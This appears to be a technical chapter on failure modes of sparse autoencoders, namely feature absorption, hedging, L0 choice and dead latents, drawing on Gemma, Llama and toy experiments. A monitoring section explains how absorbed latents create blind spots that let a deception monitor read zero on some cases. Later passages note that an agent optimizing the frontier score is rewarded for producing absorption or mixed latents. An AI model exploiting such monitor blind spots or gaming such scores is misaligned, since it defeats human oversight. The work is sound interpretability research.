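When the child is present, the general latent now fires weakly, and it doesn't fire at all if the parent is weak. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The numbers fit the family of weights in the proof almost exactly, with $\delta = 0.78$ and decoder directions of length 1. With those weights, the general latent should fire at the parent's strength minus 0.78, which gives 0.22, 0.12 and zero, and the specific latent should fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$.

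Absorption stays partial here because the specific latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, however strong the parent is. The general latent can make up a shortfall by firing weakly, but it cannot subtract an excess because its activations are never negative. A $\delta$ below 1 makes an excess rarer.

Absorption also occurred in a looser hierarchy. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 whenever both were present, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.33. This $\delta$ causes a squared error of about 0.1 on inputs where the child occurs alone, even when the specific latent fires at the best strength.

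To test a design without an L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 features, with $k = 2$, and again found clear absorption. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and the other ten features in 15% of inputs each, so an input contained 2.14 features on average. A clean dictionary would therefore need an average of 2.14 active latents, which exceeds the limit of 2, while a fully absorbed one needs only 1.90. The experiment shows that absorption appears when $k$ is too small for a clean dictionary, but not what would happen with $k = 3$, when a clean dictionary would also have fit.

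Both kinds of absorption also occur in SAEs trained on image models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hard form, in which the general latent stops firing when a specific one is active, from a soft form, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one gets stronger. The researchers look for the hard form by counting how often the general latent is active when the specific one is. For the soft form, they check whether the two activations rise together, as they should if stronger activation of a "tennis racket" latent is stronger evidence of tennis. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in the SAEs they tested.

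### The missing S in Gemma

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that list words with their first letters ("tartan has the first letter: T") and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They recorded the activation at that last word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the full activation, to recognize each letter. They used the probe's direction for S as their estimate of the model's own "starts with S" feature.

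Latent 6510 looks like the SAE's feature for words starting with S. It detects them with an F1 score of 0.81, and it fired on every S word in a sample prompt except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so despite its low cosine similarity, it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

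To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated individual latents by setting their values to zero. They measured the effect on the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect was negligible. So latent 1085 affects the model's answer for the first letter of "short" through its component along the "starts with S" direction.

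### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the same k-sparse probes and F1 threshold that detect splits, so that an uppercase and a lowercase latent count together.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
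3. For each of these tokens (or a random 200, if there are more), estimate the effect of ablating each latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that the exact values matter little. For example, any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work equally well, because typical cases like latent 1085 are far above that range.

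The ablation step limits the metric to layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it answers. After that, ablating latents at the word doesn't change the answer, so the metric can't detect absorption in these later layers, although Chanin and colleagues believe it continues.

The metric also undercounts absorption in the layers it does cover. It misses all partial absorption, because it requires the main latents not to fire at all, and it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction and none of them dominates. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were of one or both of these kinds.

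Their benchmark therefore uses a different score, which needs no ablation and works at every layer. For each token, let $M$ be the amount that the main latents add along the probe's direction, and $A$ the amount that other latents add. If $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component along that direction, the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

For example, if the main latents contribute 2 and the others 6, the score is 0.75. Otherwise the token's score is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens the probe classifies correctly. This method may instead overstate absorption. The definition allows minimum thresholds, but the published settings disable them, so any latent with even a slightly positive component along the probe counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is accidental. Rates from the two methods are not comparable.

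First letters are a convenient test because the correct answers are known, but spelling may not be typical of what models represent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and reports partial and full absorption separately. It counts absorption as full only when the main latents do not fire and another latent supplies at least 40% of the missing direction.

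### Wider and sparser SAEs absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers but varied a lot between letters.

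Karvonen and colleagues confirmed both trends with their own score and SAEs. In every design they tested, absorption increased as they widened the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports that absorption rises with SAE capacity in Qwen-2.5-3B.

The effect of width makes sense because a narrow SAE has no latent for "short" that could absorb anything. Widening an SAE lets it represent rarer concepts but also creates exceptions in its general latents. The effect of L0 fits the toy experiments, in which few latents can fire at once and absorption leaves room for others.

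However, raising L0 can make latents fire on the wrong tokens. In Gemma Scope, the first-letter latents of SAEs with a low L0 rarely did this but missed many right tokens, while those of SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer but fired on many wrong ones. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

### Does any limit on active latents favor absorption?

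*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces absorption to how SAEs enforce sparsity. L1 and TopK both apply to each input separately, so neither requires the SAE to represent a concept with the same latent across inputs. A lemma in the paper states that, for equal reconstruction, both methods strictly favor absorption over a clean dictionary.

Suppose an input contains the parent feature with strength $a$ and the child feature with strength $b$, and their directions are orthogonal. In a clean dictionary, two latents fire at $a$ and $b$. If a share $\alpha$ of the parent shifts to the specific latent, the general latent fires at $(1-\alpha)a$ and the specific one at $\sqrt{(\alpha a)^2 + b^2}$. Their sum is less than $a + b$, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs $\alpha a$ and $b$ is shorter than $\alpha a + b$. For $a = b = 1$, this is the formula from the earlier proof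 with decoder directions of length 1. The L1 half of the lemma extends that proof to other strengths and avoids its problem with long vectors.

For TopK, Jin and colleagues compare only no absorption and full absorption ($\alpha = 1$). Two latents fire without absorption, but only one fires with full absorption, which frees a slot for another feature. Partial absorption still takes two slots.

The condition of equal reconstruction is restrictive. A latent has a single decoder direction, so to reconstruct every input exactly, the specific latent would always have to point along $\alpha a f_1 + b f_2$, which is possible only if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ never changes. (The formula that Jin and colleagues print for this direction doesn't match the rest of their proof, because at $\alpha = 0$ it gives the parent's direction instead of the child's.) The lemma also assumes a strict hierarchy, in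 which the child never appears without the parent.

Suppose the ratio of parent to child varies across inputs, while the specific latent's direction contains equal parts of each. On an input with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the specific latent alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. If the specific latent fires at 0.71 and the general latent at 0.5, the reconstruction is exact, and the activations sum to 1.21 instead of the 1.5 of a clean dictionary. The L1 penalty therefore still favors absorption on this input, in its partial form, but both latents fire, so no slot becomes free. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the specific latent alone again leaves an error of at least 0.125, and the general latent can't reduce it because its activation would have to be negative.

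A TopK SAE minimizes error for a given $k$, so full absorption helps only if using the freed slot for another feature removes more error than the mismatch adds. In this example, a feature with strength 0.5 would remove an error of 0.25, which is enough, but one with strength 0.3 would remove only 0.09, which is not. TopK therefore does not strictly favor absorption. The pressure toward absorption depends on how steady the ratio is and how many other features compete for slots, and it should be greatest when $k$ is small.

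In practice, TopK SAEs show substantial absorption. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$, Jin and colleagues measured an absorption score of 0.27 for TopK and 0.20 for BatchTopK. Absorption also varies between models. With BatchTopK at layer 20, they measured 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, a difference that the lemma does not explain.

### Why silent exceptions matter for monitoring

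SAEs could be used to monitor a model for unwanted behavior by checking whether a certain latent fires. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deception as cases where the latent would have to track the behavior completely, but absorption makes that unsafe to assume. For example, an SAE might have one latent for deceptive text in general and another for fake invoices. If the invoice latent has fully absorbed the deception latent, a monitor that watches only the deception latent will read zero on fake invoices.

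An absorbed exception is worse than random errors because it can make a detector miss the same kind of case every time, whereas a detector that misses a random 5% of cases will probably catch someone who tries repeatedly. Lowering the alarm threshold won't help if the latent's value is exactly zero.

The usual checks on a latent are poorly suited to finding such exceptions. Researchers mostly look at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly, which can reveal false positives but not false negatives. Automated tests include only a little random text. In the test Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model judges 14 passages per latent, 10 of them random. If one random passage in 100 contains the concept and one in 20 of those is an exception, only about one test in 200 will include an exception.

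Absorption may also make it harder to change a model's behavior through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the edit changed Gemma's answer completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a general latent does nothing on words where it is already inactive. Chanin and colleagues did not test whether absorption was the cause.

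The model still has the information, since the linear probe recognized "short" as an S word from the same activation that the SAE received. Researchers with labeled examples of the behavior can train such a probe instead, but SAEs are most attractive when no labels exist, which is also when the exceptions are hardest to find.

### Absorption and the frontier score

Absorption in any one hierarchy reduces L0 only slightly. A token has only one first letter, so absorbing first letters can remove at most one active latent per token, or 1% of the active latents at an L0 of 100. Nobody has measured the total reduction over all the hierarchies in a language model.

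Comparisons between designs suggest that an SAE can have much less absorption and still preserve the model's behavior about as well. Jin and colleagues trained a plain TopK SAE and one with an added regularizer on a billion tokens. Both scored 0.9631 out of 1 for preserving the model's output distribution, but the absorption score was 0.065 with the regularizer and 0.299 without it. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a design's rank on the frontier did not predict its rank on absorption. For example, Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than a design called p-annealing but had more absorption.

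Full absorption improves the frontier score because it lowers L0 at the same error or frees a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere. The score does not detect partial absorption, which leaves L0 unchanged and need not affect the error. An agent that maximizes the score therefore has a small incentive to produce absorption and none to remove it. Choosing a wide dictionary and a low L0 will increase absorption further.

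## Mixed latents when too few latents may fire or exist

A narrow dictionary has less absorption than a wide one, but it is prone to feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) introduced this term in *Feature Hedging*, where they found that when an SAE has fewer latents than its data has features, its latents mix in parts of the missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same mixing in SAEs that have enough latents but allow too few of them to fire at once.

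Hedging and absorption both put several features into one latent, but they arise under different conditions:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | a hierarchy, or nearly one | any correlation, positive or negative |
| What rewards it | fewer or weaker active latents | lower reconstruction error |
| Latents available | both features have one | one feature has none, or its latent can't fire |
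| A latent's encoder and decoder | differ | contain the same mixture |
| A wider dictionary | makes it worse | makes it milder |

When L0 is too low, the limit on active latents creates the shortage, but the reconstruction error is what makes mixing pay.

### A latent tilted toward its neighbor

Suppose, for example, that features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each has its own latent, but only one latent may fire per input. B occurs alone with probability $b$ and together with A with probability $c$. A may also occur alone. The SAE reconstructs either feature exactly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it can reconstruct only one, so the squared error is 1. The average squared error is therefore $c$.

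Now tilt B's latent by an angle $\theta$ toward A. When B occurs alone, this latent no longer fits exactly and leaves an error of $\sin^2\theta$. When both occur, the tilted latent fits the sum better than A's latent does, so it fires and leaves an error of only $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error becomes

$$b\,\sin^2\theta + c\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The slope of the error at $\theta = 0$ is $-2c$, so a small tilt lowers the error if A and B ever occur together. This is because the gain grows in proportion to $\theta$, while the damage grows only with $\theta^2$. For $b = c = 0.1$, the error falls from 0.100 to about 0.038 at a tilt of about 32 degrees. The latent's direction is then 0.85 parts B and 0.53 parts A, and we can no longer tell from its firing whether A is present.

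If B never occurred without A, $b$ would be zero, and the best tilt would be 45 degrees with no error, which is full absorption. When B also occurs alone, the best direction is a compromise that fits neither kind of input exactly.

The same formula applies when the dictionary is too narrow. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for two features, a general one and a specific one that never occurs without it. In one case from Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, the general feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with the specific feature in another 10%. According to the formula, the error is lowest when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees from the general feature's direction toward the specific one's, which reduces the error from 0.100 to 0.070. Their loss curves also have their minimum between the two directions, and adding an L1 penalty did not move that minimum.

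### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. In each case the latent mainly learned the first feature, and the question was what happened to the second:

| How the features occur | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | the first feature alone | none needed |
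| The second only with the first | the first plus some of the second | no improvement |
| Positively correlated | the first plus some of the second | removed the mixing |
| Negatively correlated | the first minus some of the second | no improvement |

In the hierarchical case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. The formula above predicts 0.24 for these frequencies.

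The L1 penalty helps only with positive correlation because mixing makes the latent fire more often only in that case. A latent that contains some of the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone. In a strict hierarchy, the second feature never occurs alone, and a negative component can only make the latent fire less. When the researchers gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both correlated features exactly, even with a weak penalty, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing.

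When the features were independent, the decoder bias, a constant added to every reconstruction, included the missing second feature. This feature occurred in 20% of inputs, and the bias contained it at a strength of 0.2, the best constant guess for a feature the SAE cannot track.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement along random directions. They call the average result the hedging degree.

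On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, which fits the toy result that an L1 penalty can suppress mixing between positively correlated features. But the measure probably includes some feature splitting. If a new latent takes over the digits from a general base64 latent, the general latent's direction also moves away from the new latent's.

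In one test, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on stylesheets linked in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link stylesheets and other files. We would expect a narrow SAE to hedge on a hierarchy like this.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about narrow dictionaries. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an undersized dictionary with appropriate sparsity approximately recovers the most common features. The result covers features whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. They also trained SAEs on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every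 larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

This does not rule out hedging, because a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. The 32-degree tilt in the example would count as a match. Peng and colleagues also found clear mixtures among the smaller SAE's latents. One fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise, for which the largest SAE had more specific latents.

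### Too few active latents

To study L0 separately from width, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs one latent for every feature. Their smallest data set had five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input, which they call the true L0. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature, but none of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlation negative, these four latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as the L0 moved further from the true L0. Below an L0 of 1.7, the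 latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Using this latent to push a model toward French poetry also pushes it away from Harry Potter, in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

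The main experiment used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures but many remained correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

The researchers also built an SAE by hand from the true features and let it use only 5 latents at a time. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. The hand-built SAE reconstructed worse at every L0 below 11, so it would look inferior on a plot of the sparsity–reconstruction frontier even though its dictionary was correct. According to the essay *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the latents of the better-scoring SAE had "virtually no relation" to the true features at an L0 of 1.

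The comparison puts the correct dictionary at a slight disadvantage, because the hand-built SAE had no decoder bias, while a trained SAE can use its bias to supply the average of whatever it leaves out. A rough calculation from the features' frequencies suggests that the best bias would close about a third of the gap at an L0 of 5, so most of the advantage must come from the mixed latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides some further support from larger synthetic data, where the design with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents.

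### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this. Both assume perpendicular features, an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder, and no biases. Theorem F.1 covers two features and one active latent, as in the example with A and B. If the features ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them.

Theorem F.2 extends this to any number of features and any $k$. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but its own latent is left out. Call these inputs $S$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If we tilt latent $i$ toward feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

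$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(S)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid S\,]$$

On all other inputs, the error rises only with $\varepsilon^2$. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training will move away from it no matter how close it starts. When the strengths are 1 and $P(S) = c$, the formula gives a slope of $-2c$, as in the example.

The condition holds if any input has more than $k$ active features. Setting $k$ to the true L0 does not avoid this in a TopK SAE, because the true L0 is an average and many inputs have more active features than that. BatchTopK can give these inputs more latents, which is consistent with its perfect result at an L0 of 11.

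The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. Strengths are positive, so the slope is always negative, and a latent should take on a positive amount of every feature that is sometimes present but left out when the latent fires. But in the five-feature data, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper attributes the negative mixing to a change of sign in the average of $m_i m_j$, but an average of positive products cannot be negative.

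The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. Once the bias supplies the average amount of each omitted feature, tilting a latent toward or away from an omitted feature helps only if that feature tends to be more or less present than usual when the latent fires. This doesn't happen if the features are independent. If they are negatively correlated, the omitted feature tends to be less present than usual when the latent fires, so giving the latent a negative component of that feature lowers the error.

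Raising L0 later in training may not fix latents that became mixed while it was too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data, gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then holding it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, apparently because it had settled in a local minimum. Longer training at the correct L0 might have fixed more of them, but using a very sparse SAE as the starting point for a denser one risks carrying over its mixed latents.

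When L0 is too high, an SAE can reconstruct the data equally well in many ways, and the reconstruction error does not favor the correct one. The essay *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes SAEs trained on a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. The latents were slightly distorted at an L0 of 6 and mostly broken at 8, but neither SAE showed the systematic mixing that appeared at 4. The essay also describes an SAE trained on two reconstruction errors at once, one computed with 4 active latents and the other with 8. When the second error had 20 times the weight of the first, the SAE recovered all 20 features, even though neither 4 nor 8 was the true L0.

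### Detecting an L0 that is too low

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose measuring the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

They call this the decoder pairwise cosine similarity. For example, if two latents for perpendicular features each also contain a third feature, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.15. The absolute value makes negative mixtures count too. In the 50-feature data, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

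The calculation needs only the decoder's weights, not labels or known features, but finding the minimum requires training SAEs at many values of L0. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on toy data but took a lot of tuning on language models.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each SAE they calculated $c_{dec}$ and ran more than 100 k-sparse probing tasks. In Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum. In Gemma, it was high at low L0 but almost flat over a wide range of higher L0, so the exact location of the minimum was not very informative. In both models, the curve bent upward as L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near this bend.

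At layer 12 of Gemma, similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs the researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100. If the estimates are right, many commonly used SAEs contain mixed latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, rather than for finding the exact optimum. It agrees imperfectly with probing, mainly at high L0, so they advise using both where labeled data exist. They tested only a few layers of two models, and their toy data contain only features that correspond to single directions.

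The measure would also make a poor reward on its own. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained dictionary scores very well. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity between random directions is about 0.017. The measure is informative only when comparing dictionaries already fitted to the data.

### Whether a real model has a true L0

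The toy experiments have a correct L0 because the researchers decided how many features each input contains. It is less obvious that a language model has a correct L0.

A line of punctuation presumably involves fewer concepts than a sentence from a legal contract, so an average L0 that is right for the data as a whole could still be too low for the most complex inputs. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes an SAE that estimates how complex a text is and uses more latents for more complex texts. *SoftSAE* (2026) describes one that learns how many latents to use for each input.

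The best L0 may also differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in a Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750 were cleaner than at an L0 of 200, while others were more mixed. They suspect that the same L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. BatchTopK can't correct this, because after training it uses a single threshold for the whole dictionary. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did better at probing when L0 was high.

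The right L0 also depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The 25 most common features have a combined L0 of 7.6, and the latents were cleanest when the SAE's L0 was near this value, although the narrow width still caused hedging. An L0 that suits one width may therefore be too high for a narrower SAE and too low for a wider one.

A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what happens if a model has a nearly infinite number of features, most of them very rare. An author replied that only a few should still be active on any given input. This answers the question if each feature is clearly present or absent. But if many features are faintly present on every input, the number of active ones depends on the threshold we choose, and feature manifolds make them even harder to count.

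Other measures of quality also favor a lower L0. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope worked best at an L0 between about 25 and 100. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the share of interpretable latents in SAEs for Qwen3-8B declined as $k$ rose from 10 to 160. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs for each of several values of $k$, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if both of the other SAEs had a similar one:

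| $k$ | Latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

These results come from Pythia-70m, a small model with 512-dimensional activations, where 256 active latents is half the number of dimensions. The collapse at $k = 256$ is therefore little evidence about an L0 of 200 in Gemma. Stability is also weak evidence against hedging, because the correlations in the data determine which features mix, so SAEs with different starting weights could easily learn the same mixtures.

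One result from real models does support the idea that a low L0 distorts latents. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect texts starting with the letter "a". As they widened the SAE, these latents first got worse, as in ordinary feature splitting, then recovered at the largest widths. But the narrower SAEs also had a smaller $k$, and when they raised $k$ to match the widest SAEs, the decline disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

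The objection is therefore right that no single L0 is correct, but some L0s are still worse than others. Mixing improves reconstruction whenever the SAE has to leave out correlated features that matter for reconstruction, and a very low L0 makes it leave out such features on almost every input. An L0 of 10 can be clearly too low for a model even if nobody can say whether 150 or 250 is right.

### A sparsity penalty that made latents harder to interpret

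Anthropic met a related conflict between score and quality in 2024 while trying to remove the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. The researchers replaced the L1 penalty on a latent's value $x$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero, this penalty rises as steeply as an L1 penalty with weight $A$, so it still pushes weak latents toward zero. For large values it levels off at $A/B$, so a strongly active latent gains almost nothing by shrinking.

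The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but people found their latents much harder to interpret. Choosing SAEs by this trade-off alone would therefore have favored the less interpretable ones. The researchers traced the problem to latents that fired very often, some of them on more than 10% of inputs. They varied both constants and changed the architecture in several ways, but none of this solved the problem, and they set the approach aside. They did not establish whether the frequent latents were mixtures of correlated features, so this is not a confirmed case of hedging.

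The tanh function alone doesn't explain the 2024 result, because a tanh penalty can work in another design. In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that combines this penalty with JumpReLU thresholds and a small extra penalty on latents that don't fire. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this recipe on the 50-feature data, L0 stayed close to the correct value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

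### Hedging and the frontier score

The frontier score rewards mixed latents whenever the dictionary is too narrow or L0 is too low, because they reconstruct correlated features better than clean latents do. Under those limits, an agent that found the correct dictionary would score lower than one that mixed features. If the agent can choose its own L0, a large penalty on active latents will push it further into the range where mixing raises the score.

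## Latents that never fire and latents that fire too often

Anthropic's tanh SAEs were hard to interpret because of latents that fired on too many inputs. Large dictionaries also often contain many latents that never fire.

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired on any of 10 million tokens. In one of their tests, with about 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent should fire about 160 times over that many tokens. The cutoff can also include latents that still fire, but rarely. A latent for a feature that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens would be classified as dead in about 37% of stretches of that length.

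Other studies use different cutoffs, so their counts of dead latents are hard to compare. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire during a full pass through the training data. *SynthSAEBench* uses a cutoff of a million synthetic samples.

### How a latent stops learning

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE misses. In a TopK SAE, if latent $i$ fires at strength $f_i$, the gradients for its decoder direction $d_i$ and encoder direction $e_i$ are

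$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = -2\,(r \cdot d_i)\, x$$

If the latent doesn't fire, both gradients are zero. A latent can then die as follows:

1. On every token in a batch, at least $k$ other latents have higher values, so the latent stays off.
2. Its gradients are zero, so its weights don't change.
3. The latents that did fire turn toward the activations they fired on and respond to similar ones more strongly next time.
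4. The idle latent now has to beat stronger competitors with the same weights as before.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, latents $a$, $b$ and $c$ respond to the activation (3, 4.5) with values of 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With $k = 1$, only $c$ fires and learns. If all the data look like this activation, $a$ and $b$ will never fire.

In an SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent can die even without competition from other latents. If it contributes too little to the reconstruction, shrinkage can reduce its value to zero on every input. The penalty then no longer affects it, but it also gets no training signal that would revive it. Dead latents sometimes recover by chance, when changes in other latents or in a shared bias let them fire again.

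Wide dictionaries make the problem of dead latents worse because each latent is trained on fewer tokens. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, an average latent fires about twice per batch, and many healthy latents don't fire in a given batch.

### Keeping latents alive

Gao and colleagues note that Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents in 2024, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own tests without measures to keep latents alive, up to 90% died, which made the reconstruction error much worse. The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues had 28% higher error with 12,288 latents than with 98,304, so losing seven eighths of an SAE's latents might increase its error by roughly that much.

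Gao and colleagues found two effective remedies for latents that never fire. The first is to start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. This probably helps because a latent with two unrelated random directions detects one direction in the input but adds a different one to the reconstruction. This often increases the error, so training pushes the latent's value down toward zero.

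The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from:

1. The SAE reconstructs the activation as usual, leaving the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the latents currently marked as dead, the procedure selects those with the highest encoder values, typically 512 of them.
3. These latents' values and decoder directions give a second reconstruction, $\hat{e}$, which should match the error $e$.
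4. The total loss becomes $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32.

The dead latents thus learn to predict the error left by the live ones, without contributing to the main reconstruction. A dead latent becomes live again when its value is high enough to rank among the top $k$. The extra loss increases training compute by only about 10%. With both remedies, 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

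Other methods can also limit dead latents. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 and reset their dead latents four times during training. On GPT-4, they instead raised the L1 penalty gradually at the start. These SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

O'Neill and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to train SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, and no latents were dead at the end of training. But these SAEs were small. With 9,216 latents and $k = 64$, an average latent fires on about 1 abstract in 144, so it gets gradient updates much more often than a latent in a dictionary of millions.

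### Dead latents at low L0

The auxiliary loss does not always eliminate dead latents. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, BatchTopK SAEs trained with it had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested parts each have to reconstruct the input, had the most dead latents.

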